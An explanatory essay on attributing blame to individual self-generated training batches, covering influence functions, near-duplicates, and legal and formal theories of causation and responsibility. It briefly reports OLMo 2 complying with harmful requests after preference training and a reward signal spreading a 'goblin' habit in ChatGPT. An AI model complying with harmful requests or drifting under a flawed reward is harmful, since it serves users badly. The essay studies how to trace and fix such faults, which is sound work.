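# Can one batch be blamed when a model trains on its own overlapping outputs?

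## Self-generated training batches and the question of blame

Training-data attribution is machine learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to the data behind it. Researchers ask how something a trained model does would have differed if some of the training data had been missing or changed. For most of the field's history, the data came from outside the model, such as labelled photographs or text gathered from the web. Language models now also train on text they wrote themselves, sometimes over many rounds. Each round adds a log entry that pairs a batch of examples with a change to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

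When a model trained on its own outputs develops a bad habit, the question of which batch caused it may have one answer, several, or none, depending on what "caused" means. The batches tend to resemble one another, they all affect the same weights, and each helps shape the batches generated after it.

### How a model trains on its own output

A self-training loop starts with the current model writing candidate examples. A filter keeps some of them, based on a test score, a second model's judgement or the model's own rating. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce text like the kept examples, and the adjusted model writes the next set of candidates. In their survey of such methods, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a system as self-improving if the loop runs without human correction and each round builds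 on what earlier rounds produced. They allow outside help from automated verifiers or teacher models.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT in which a model writes training text for its own next update. The model reads a short passage and lists some of its implications. This list is called a "self-edit" (in other tasks, a self-edit also sets things like the learning rate). After fine-tuning on the list, the updated model answers questions about the passage without having it in view. Its accuracy on those questions is the reward for the self-edit.

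Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of training to improve the model's self-edits. In each round, they sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each self-edit under three random seeds, for a total of 750 small training runs per round. They then fine-tuned the model itself on the best self-edit for each passage. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on the passage plus self-edits it wrote before the two rounds. After the two rounds it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it got from training text written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

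Those figures come from one passage at a time. Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of passages, made a lasting update from its self-edit for each one, and re-tested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse, although the method included nothing to prevent forgetting. If the model could answer questions about the first passage after one update but not after eight, it would be hard to say which update was to blame. Each of the seven later self-edits may have done a little damage, or the last may have caused the failure after the others had weakened what the model had learned. The decline in accuracy alone is consistent with both explanations.

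By late 2026, systems of this kind work in research settings and forget much less, though with a tradeoff. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's retention of its first task after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8% by mixing in material from earlier tasks, but in the six-task runs the model learned roughly half as much from each new task. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its weights directly, with no training step, and the model gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate.

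### Batches, target behaviours and v(S)

From here on, a *batch* is the set of self-generated examples used for one logged weight update. In each of SEAL's two training rounds, the 50 winning self-edits make up one batch. In the stream of passages, each self-edit is its own batch. The 750 trial copies add no batches, because Zweiger and colleagues used them only to score candidates and did not carry their weights forward.

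The *target behaviour* is the measured property of the later model that someone wants to explain. It could be the share of questions about the first passage that the model gets wrong, or how often it complies with dangerous requests. It has to be a number, and the choice of number matters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier and calculated how an update on each training example would change its handling of a given test image. They measured the change in the loss, the raw score for a class (the logit), and a soft and a hard version of the margin between the right class and its rivals. The training examples ranked in the same order by loss and soft margin, but the logit and the hard margin gave significantly different rankings. Approximation error cannot explain the disagreement, because they computed all four exactly. So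 "answers wrongly" and "gives the right answer a low probability" may well trace back to different data, even in the same model.

v(S) is the level of the target behaviour in a model trained on the set of batches S. If N is the full log, v(N) is the level in the actual model, and v of the empty set is the level before any self-training. The values for opening stretches of the log also come from real models, since the model after its first three updates had trained on exactly the first three batches. Nobody has trained a model on any other subset, such as the full log without its second batch. A log of 20 batches has more than a million subsets, so people estimate most values of v or do without them.

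v(S) must also be an average over training runs, because results can vary widely between runs. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a habit planted in a small language model, which was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with a particular nonsense reply. After three runs that differed only in their random seeds, the habit appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If the rate fell from 70% to 40% after retraining once without a suspect batch, that would not prove that the batch was responsible, since changing the seed alone produced a difference of as much as 60 percentage points.

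### What a blame claim is for

People want to know which batch is to blame because they plan to act on the answer, and the action they plan affects what they need to know.

They may want to delete data and retrain. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data. After a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model had begun to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri scored all 378,341 pairs by how closely each one's training signal matched the unwanted change in the model's internal activations. They then altered the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retrained. Removing those pairs cut the harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut them by 78%. (The answers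 came from a pool of 20 models, so this was model-written data without being strictly self-generated.)

A second use is rollback, which returns the model to an earlier state. Liu and colleagues designed their method partly for this. It stores new knowledge in a separate file, and an operator can subtract that file to recover the released model exactly. Someone planning to restore an old checkpoint mostly needs to know which version was the last one before things went wrong. Restoring it discards everything the model has learned since, including what it learned from good batches.

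The fault may also lie in whatever produced the examples. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case in a commercial product. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and kept rising with later models. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward signal meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI's explanation includes a feedback loop, in which outputs with the habit went back into fine-tuning data and made later models more prone to it. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training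 data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. Deleting one batch of text containing "goblin" would probably have achieved little, since the same reward would have given such text higher scores in the next batch.

### Three requirements for a definite answer

For "this batch is to blame" to be a claim that could be true or false, it should meet three requirements.

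First, the counterfactual must be fully specified. Blaming a batch means saying that things would have gone differently without it, but "without it" can mean many things. Li and colleagues define an influence score as the expected change in a behaviour B when an intervention P alters the data and a training process T turns the altered data into a new model. Changing B, P or T changes what the score measures. In their image-classifier experiment, deleting an example and giving it extra weight produced diverging rankings. The effect of one extra gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of slightly reweighting an example and letting the model reach its new optimum.

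When working from a training log, it is easy to miss that a batch's effect depends on which alternative training run we compare against. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole training stage as the difference between the actual model and one that skipped that stage's updates but ran all the others. This definition is clear, but we could instead replace the skipped updates with the same number of updates on neutral data. The two comparisons can give different answers because a model that skips updates has also trained for less time. With self-generated data, we must also choose whether to keep the later batches as logged or have the altered model generate new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) treats this choice as a separate part of the question.

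The second requirement is that the verdict should not depend on arbitrary choices, the main one being how the log is divided into batches. In each SEAL training round, Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 examples, ten at a time, in two passes, which makes ten gradient steps. A developer could log the round as one batch of 50, five batches of ten or 50 batches of one, and the weights would be the same. Some dependence on the division is harmless, since a tenth of a batch should get less blame than the whole. But it is a problem if the same 50 examples get heavy blame when logged as one batch and hardly any when logged as five, because the verdict then depends on record-keeping.

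Dividing the outputs into batches also limits what anyone can find out afterwards. Nautiyal recorded one gradient per training step, so every output in a step received the same score. The attribution methods could then identify steps that had trained the model, but not which outputs within a step showed the habit.

The third requirement is that the scores of single batches should predict what removing several of them would do. Few people with a serious problem will delete one batch and stop. Xiao and Aranguri scored each pair separately and then altered 30,000 together. If φᵢ is the score of batch i and R is the set of batches someone plans to remove, the simplest form of the requirement is

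v(N) − v(N without R) ≈ the sum of φᵢ over the batches in R.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a training stage by adding up the estimated effects of its single steps. The addition follows from a first-order approximation, which ignores any interaction between the steps. If effects do add up, choosing what to delete is easy, because the most influential set of a given size is just the items with the highest individual scores (*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, 2026). If they don't, the ten highest-ranked batches may not be the best ten to delete, even when every batch's individual score is correct. Xiao and Aranguri's retraining is good evidence that their 30,000 pairs mattered as a group, but much weaker evidence for the score of any one pair.

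Anyone can meet the first requirement by writing down enough detail. The other two also depend on how the batches combine, which careful wording cannot determine.

### Four identical batches

A case small enough to solve by hand lets us check blame scores against exact values of v. The model has a single parameter, θ, which also represents the target behaviour. The behaviour is absent at θ = 0 and fully present at θ = 1. The log holds four identical batches. Each contributes a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 1, so each batch pushes θ toward 1. A ridge penalty, a standard term that penalizes large parameter values, adds ½θ² and pulls θ back toward 0. The penalty has weight 1, the same as one batch.

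Training on k of the batches means finding the θ that minimises

L(θ) = (k/2)(θ − 1)² + ½θ².

At the minimum the slope is zero:

k(θ − 1) + θ = 0, so (k + 1)θ = k, and θ = k/(k + 1).

The second derivative is k + 1, which is always positive, so this is the only minimum. Li and colleagues chose a penalised model for their image experiment because it too has a unique optimum, so retraining gives one exact result whatever the random seed.

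The counterfactual is fully specified as well. The batches are fixed in advance, and leaving some out means minimising the same loss over those that remain. It matters that the batch losses are summed. If training averaged them and kept the penalty as it is, k would cancel, and one batch would give θ = 0.5 just as four would. With the sum, v depends only on how many batches are in the set:

| Batches in the training set (k) | v = k/(k + 1) |
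|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 |

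## Removing one batch when the others say the same thing

The most direct way to test a suspect batch is to leave it out, train on the rest and see what changes. The *removal effect* of batch i is the fall in the target behaviour when training omits i and keeps every other batch:

removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

Researchers also call this leave-one-out influence. In the four-batch example, v is 0.8 with all four batches and 0.75 with any three, so each batch has a removal effect of 0.05. Removing all four lowers v from 0.8 to 0. The four removal effects add up to 0.2, a quarter of the batches' combined effect.

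More copies widen the gap. With n identical batches, v = n/(n + 1), so leaving one out changes v by

n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1)).

A batch with no copies has a removal effect of 0.5. One of ten copies has a removal effect of about 0.009, and one of twenty about 0.002, although twenty copies together raise v above 0.95. So the more often a model trains on the same bad material, the less responsible each batch appears by this measure.

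### The argument that no batch is to blame

Someone defending any one of the four batches could argue like this:

1. A batch is to blame for a behaviour only if removing that batch would have made a real difference to the behaviour.
2. Removing any one of these batches makes almost no difference.
3. Removing all of them makes a large difference.
4. So the collection is to blame, and no batch in it is.

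The claim about single removals holds only while the other batches stay in place. If a developer deletes the four batches one at a time, v falls by 0.05, then 0.083, then 0.167, then 0.5. The last deletion lowers v ten times as much as the first, though the batches are identical. A small removal effect therefore reflects which other batches remain as much as the batch itself.

"Almost no difference" still means some difference, but in a real model, noise can hide an effect of 0.05, or five percentage points. If results varied as much as they did across Nautiyal's random seeds, where the standard deviation was 30 points, a developer would need nearly 300 training runs with the batch and as many without it just to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 2.5 points, half the size of the effect.

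The claim about the whole collection is true in the toy model because nothing else pushes θ up. In practice, checking it requires removing the whole group and retraining, as Xiao and Aranguri did. The claim would be false if the model already had the habit before self-training began.

That leaves two questions. The first, a factual one, is whether the batches in a self-training log overlap enough that removing one changes so little. The second is whether a batch can be blamed only if removing it makes a difference.

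### How repetitive one model's outputs are

Language models often repeat themselves when asked the same open-ended question many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real chatbot queries with no single right answer. They used settings that allow plenty of variety and reported 25 models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to one query. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

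That contrast is less stark than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs mostly answer different questions. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two answers to the same question will be more similar than that. They measured a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when a language model labelled the idea in each answer. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

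Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt in a similar style. This doesn't explain all of it, because the same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. It is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and set the pilot aside.

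The comparison with people matters little for blame, which depends on whether one batch could have stood in for another. On that question, the two teams are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models and 12 topics. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. If a model trained on ten batches of such metaphors, the river comparison would appear in all of them, and deleting one batch would do little to remove it from the model's output. But 23 other comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. A comparison that rare could easily come from only one or two batches, in which case a removal test might well detect their influence.

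Similar embeddings are only a rough guide to redundancy in training, though. Answers to different prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, yet two of them can teach the same habit, as when OpenAI's "goblin" habit spread through answers on many subjects. Closeness in meaning can also hide differences in behaviour. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, holding their general ability fixed. It found no clear relation between how close two models' open-ended answers were in meaning and how often the models chose the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The study compared models, not batches, so its result is only a reason for caution. The better test is to train with and without one of several near-copies.

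### Near-duplicates in a training set

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, ran that test on single training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions paired with their answers. Of the 1,500 records in their dataset, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals and four near-duplicates of each, made by replacing one random token (a word or part of a word) in the answer with another. They then trained 1,000 copies of the model, giving each record a 50% chance of being in each copy's training set.

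A record's *self-influence* is the difference between the average loss on that record in models that trained on it and in models that did not. It averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates, about a third as much.

Self-influence does not measure how well a model has learned a text, because the model had learned the records with near-duplicates better than the unique ones, despite their lower self-influence. Meeus and colleagues gave a model trained on all 1,500 records only the questions and scored its answers with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.363 for records with near-duplicates and 0.070 for unique ones. Scores stayed low throughout for records outside the training set.

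The recovered text was often close to the original without matching it. In one example, the model had trained on an answer about how a fish wholesaler invented the name "Chilean sea bass". When asked where the name came from, it reproduced most of the answer, including the two names the wholesaler had considered and rejected, but got the wholesaler's name and the decade wrong. That answer scored 0.499. Scores varied a lot between records, with a standard deviation of 0.313.

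The study's design partly explains why self-influence was as high as 0.495. On average, each training set contained only two of the other four versions, so each version overlapped with fewer others than it would in the full set. In the four-batch example, removing a batch from the full log has an effect of 0.05, but the average effect is 0.1625 when each of the other three batches is present half the time. Removing one version from the complete set of 1,500 records would probably have changed the loss by less than 0.495.

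Meeus and colleagues also measured how much every record affected the loss on every other one, which can help an investigator spot redundancy. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For a record with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times. They found the same pattern without planting any copies when they trained 1,000 image classifiers on samples from 20,000 photographs. One picture had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A removal effect near zero could mean that a batch is harmless or that another batch nearly duplicates it. If several batches have similar influence on the same behaviour, that suggests they are near-duplicates, although detecting this took 1,000 training runs.

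### When no single cause was necessary

With enough overlap, removing a single batch can have very little effect. Whether that clears each batch depends on the argument's opening claim that a batch is to blame only if removing it would have made a difference. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces it to David Hume.

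The but-for test requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so suppose the developer counts the habit as present when θ reaches 0.65. One carrier, meaning a batch that pushes the model toward the habit, takes θ to 0.5, and two take it to 0.667. The log holds four carriers, and any two are enough to produce the habit. If one were deleted, the other three would still produce it, so the but-for test doesn't count any of the four as a cause.

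This is *overdetermination*, where several causes are present and fewer of them would have been enough. The standard example in law is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test works only where there is no overdetermination. They say that such cases are not rare and that almost everyone counts each of the two fires as a cause.

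Defenders of the test have tried to rescue it by describing the harm in more detail. Without the second fire, the house would not have burned down in quite the same way or left the same debris. A developer could likewise ask what caused θ to be exactly 0.8, and every batch would then be necessary. Wright and Puppe reply that this trick can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. A batch that moved θ from 0.799 to 0.8 would also count as a cause. The objection has full force when the developer wants to know why the model crossed a threshold. It is weaker when people care about the exact level of θ. If every increase in θ does a little more harm, then 0.05 is a small but real contribution.

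Another way to save the but-for test is to blame the collection of batches but none of its members, which is where the argument about the four batches ends up. Wright and Puppe call this illogical and show that it can count a batch that did nothing as part of the cause. If a fifth batch of arithmetic exercises has no effect on the habit, deleting all five still removes the habit, so the five together pass the test. Shrinking the collection until every member is needed excludes the arithmetic but doesn't identify a single collection. Deleting any three of the four batches that carry the habit is enough to remove it, so there are four smallest collections, each leaving out a different batch that is just like the rest.

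The but-for test is appealing partly because it is easy to confuse whether a batch contributed to the habit with whether the model would have been any better without it. Courts sometimes limit a defendant's liability because the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe treat this as a separate rule about responsibility, which people often mistake for a test of causation. The rule applies only when nobody was responsible for the alternative cause, so it does not excuse one of four equally faulty batches on the grounds that the other three would have produced the habit anyway.

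#### The NESS test

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed a different test, based on an idea of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set, or NESS. In Halpern's reconstruction, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all actually happened and that is enough for the outcome, but would not be enough without that event.

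Batches 1 and 2, together with the starting model and the training procedure, are sufficient to produce the habit, but without batch 1 the rest would not be. So batch 1 is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other three carriers. The arithmetic batch is not a cause, because removing it from any sufficient set leaves a set that is still sufficient. The NESS test therefore gives the sensible answer in both cases where the but-for test went wrong.

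The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what "sufficient" requires. Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, so the test seems to count the poison as a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and that condition was not met. Halpern agrees that this fact matters, but doubts that the ordinary meaning of "sufficient" requires it. He also asks where the additions would stop, since one could also require that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

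This is *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect before another can. It can also happen in training. Suppose the four updates run in sequence, and examples stop changing the weights once the model has the habit. Batches 1 and 2 install the habit, so batches 3 and 4 change nothing. If batch 1 had been missing, batch 3 would have helped install the habit instead. Any two or more batches still produce the habit, as before, but only the first two changed the weights. A score that depends only on which subsets produce the habit can't distinguish this case from the one where all four contributed. Distinguishing them requires checking the logged weight changes.

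#### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, avoid the word "sufficient" by writing down a causal model first. The model lists variables, such as whether each batch was in the training set, and has an equation for how each variable depends on the others. Their definition of an *actual cause* has three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
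- There is some way of setting other variables under which changing the factor changes the outcome. With the factor left as it was, the outcome must still occur under those settings, even if variables on the path between the two go back to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Batch 1 can be tested with batches 3 and 4 absent. The habit appears with batches 1 and 2, but disappears if batch 1 is also removed. If batch 1 stays, the habit remains whether batch 3, batch 4 or both are removed. So batch 1 is a cause, and by symmetry so are the others.

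The clause about the path between factor and outcome deals with preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have made a difference if Suzy had not thrown. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. Billy's throw therefore fails the test, provided the model has a variable for whether each rock hit. In the sequential training case, if the model has a variable for whether each update changed the habit, batches 1 and 2 count as causes but batches 3 and 4 do not.

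On both accounts, the but-for requirement is too strong, and the argument that no batch is to blame fails. In the simultaneous case, each of the four carriers is a cause of the habit, even though none was necessary for it.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definition counts all four batches as causes but doesn't measure how much each one mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend it to measure this. A factor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. Factors that are not causes get 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has responsibility 1.

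With four carriers and two enough for the habit, deleting two other batches makes batch 1 decisive. So k = 2 and each batch has responsibility 1/3. The four add up to 4/3. If n identical carriers are present and m suffice, then k = n − m. Moving the threshold for "present" changes m while the log and the final weights stay the same:

| Habit counts as present when θ reaches | Batches that suffice | k | Responsibility of each batch | Total |
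|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.78 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A total above 1 would be a mistake if these numbers were shares of something. They are not, and the law has cases that do not work by shares either. If both rocks hit a $100 bottle at once and Billy has no money, the American doctrine of joint and several liability lets the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy. (How to divide a fixed total among copies is the business of the Shapley value.)

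The useful part of the score is k, because k + 1 is the size of the smallest deletion that includes the batch and removes the habit, with nothing deleted needlessly. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar reading for engineering, where low responsibility for a component means the system can survive several failures. A developer who sees a responsibility of 1/3 knows that two deletions will not be enough and three might be, which the removal effect alone does not show. The exact fraction means less. Halpern notes that 1/2^k sometimes fits people's intuitions better than 1/(k + 1), and it would give each batch 1/4 instead of 1/3, but both formulas rank batches in the same order.

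The score also ignores how many ways a factor could become decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* gives a score of 1 both to the voter in a 1–0 election and to a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election, and concedes that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a related criticism using three players, which also applies to batches. Suppose the habit appears if batch 3 is in the training set, or if batches 1 and 2 both are. To remove it, the developer must delete batch 3 and one of the others. All three batches then have responsibility 1/2, although batch 3 can produce the habit on its own and must be deleted whichever of the others is chosen.

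Chockler and Halpern define "blame" as the degree of responsibility that someone should expect, given what they know. If a developer thinks it equally likely that two or three of the four carriers would be enough, the expected responsibility of each batch is (1/3 + 1/2)/2 = 5/12. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have full responsibility but no blame, if the doctor had no reason to expect the side effect. Because blame in this sense depends on what someone knew, it belongs to the people who decided to train on a batch rather than to the batch itself.

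### Verdicts that depend on the causal model

All these verdicts depend on the choice of causal model. The obvious objection is that a different choice can change the verdict even when the facts about the training run stay the same.

How the log is divided is one such choice. If we keep the threshold at 0.65 and merge the four batches into two double ones, either is enough alone, so each has responsibility 1/2. If we instead split the original four into eight halves, each pushing half as hard, then four halves are enough, k is 4, and each half has responsibility 1/5. The two halves of an original batch then add up to 2/5, compared with 1/3 for the undivided batch. A definite answer should not depend on record-keeping in this way.

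The division can even determine whether something is a cause at all. Halpern takes a case from Wright in which one factory discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the first factory could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second factory's waste never makes a difference, so it is not a cause. If the first could have discharged any amount, the second is a cause, because its 13 units would have made the difference if the first had discharged only 4. Likewise, if one batch has 15 examples that show a habit, another has 13, and 14 are enough to teach it, the smaller batch is a cause only if the causal model allows for deleting part of the larger one.

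Even with the variables fixed, a batch's responsibility can depend on which hypothetical settings we consider reasonable. In the sequential training case, we could hold fixed that batches 3 and 4 changed nothing. Batch 1 is then decisive with no other batch deleted, so its responsibility is 1. But this requires imagining a run in which batch 1 is missing and batch 3 still has no effect, contrary to how the training works. If we rule that out, we must delete batches 3 and 4 to make batch 1 decisive, which gives it a responsibility of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern found the same split for Suzy, whose responsibility is either 1 or 1/2.

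Halpern sees the dependence on a model as an advantage. He argues that people who disagree about a cause often disagree about how to describe the situation, and that a formal model makes that disagreement explicit. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer may look at the bend and a politician at the drinking age, and both may learn something useful. For the factories, Halpern suggests choosing values that match the options that were really available. If the first factory could only be switched on or off, the right values are 0 and 15.

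In a training log, whole batches are the natural variables if the developer could only run or skip each update. If the developer plans to filter individual examples and retrain, the causal model should allow partial deletions, and the smaller batch may then become a cause. Two investigators with different plans can reach different verdicts without either being wrong, as long as each states their plan.

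The reply works less well for the numerical scores, since a developer who can delete single examples can also group them in any way. For the identical batches, though, the amount of material the habit needs to reach 0.65 does not depend on the grouping. It is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, batches' worth. The log holds four batches, so the developer must delete a little over 2.14 batches' worth to get below the line. That means deleting three whole batches or five half-batches. The finer the division, the closer the required deletion comes to 2.14, whichever copies the developer picks.

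## Group influence and the sum of individual influences

A developer who has to delete three batches needs to know what removing them together will do. The *group influence* of a set of batches R is the fall in the target behaviour when training omits all of R at once:

group influence of R = v(N) − v(N without R).

In the four-batch example, it is 0.8 for all four batches and 0.133 for any two.

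Measuring group influence directly requires retraining, and a log has far more groups than batches. Even single removals require many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on faster attribution methods, measured the effect of leaving out each of 50 training examples on GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards, and repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Applying the same design to every batch and every pair of batches in a log of 20 would take 10,550. Most researchers therefore estimate the effect of each removal without retraining and add up the estimates.

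### The influence function for one batch

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a batch from the effect of reducing its weight very slightly. Give each batch i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the actual training run and would be 0 if the batch were missing. The trained parameters θ̂ minimise

w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + r(θ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on batch i and r is the penalty. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

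Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) + ∇r(θ̂) = 0.

If wᵢ changes a little, θ̂ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ gives

∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) + H · dθ̂/dwᵢ = 0, so dθ̂/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective. It measures how sharply the objective curves, and so how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by the gradient of v turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the target behaviour:

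estimated removal effect of i = −∇v(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

This is the rate at which v rises with wᵢ when every weight is 1. To use it to estimate the effect of removal, we have to assume the rate stays the same as wᵢ falls to 0.

In the four-batch example, each batch has a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 at the trained value of θ. The curvature is 5, with 4 from the batches and 1 from the penalty, and ∇v is 1 because v is θ itself. The estimate is 0.2/5 = 0.04, and the exact removal effect is 0.05.

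### Why the estimates add up

A group R can be removed gradually by lowering the weights of all its batches from 1 to 1 − t as t rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the rate at which v starts to fall is the sum of the rates for the individual batches. The first-order estimate of group influence is therefore the sum of the individual estimates, however strongly the batches interact. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and that the effects of actual retraining are not additive.

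In the example with four batches, the first-order estimate of the effect of removing them all is too small because the slope increases as batches are removed. If W is the total weight on the batches, then v = W/(W + 1), and its slope is 1/(W + 1)². The slope is 0.04 at W = 4, rises to 0.0625, 0.111 and 0.25 as batches are removed one by one, and reaches 1 when none are left. The first-order estimate uses the initial slope throughout, so it predicts that v will fall by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The actual fall is 0.8, five times as large.

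The table also includes the *solo effect*, which is the change in v when a batch is added to none of the others.

| Quantity | Each batch | Sum over four batches |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate of removal | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Exact removal effect | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Solo effect | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Actual effect of all four together | – | 0.8 |

A better estimate for single batches would close the gap between 0.16 and 0.2, but the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 would remain even if every individual score were exactly right.

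### Removing data and adding data

Papers disagree, or seem to, about whether summing individual influences overestimates or underestimates a group's effect. Heo and colleagues correctly say that it does both for near-duplicate examples. They write in their introduction that summing overestimates the effect of adding the examples, and a few pages later that it underestimates the effect of removing them.

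The first-order estimate of 0.16 can be too small or too large. Removing the four batches lowers v by 0.8, much more than the estimate, but adding four more copies to the log would raise v from 4/5 to 8/9, or by only 0.089. So with redundant data, the sum of individual influences understates the effect of removing batches together and overstates the effect of adding them together. The exact single-batch effects follow the same rule. Removal effects sum to 0.2, which is less than the true 0.8, and solo effects sum to 2.0, which is more. If batches have more effect together than separately, both inequalities reverse.

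Papers also use different sign conventions. The formula that introduced influence functions to modern machine learning gives the effect of increasing an example's weight. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it with the opposite sign because they are interested in removal. When the target is a loss, removing a helpful example raises the target. Before comparing scores from two papers, it helps to check whether a positive score means that the example raised the target or that removing it would.

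### Rankings that held and magnitudes that did not

The first careful test of summed influence gave a fairly encouraging result. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points. They chose most groups to be hard cases, such as points with similar features or points with a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

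The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means identical rankings). The predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small, but they were not consistently too small for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

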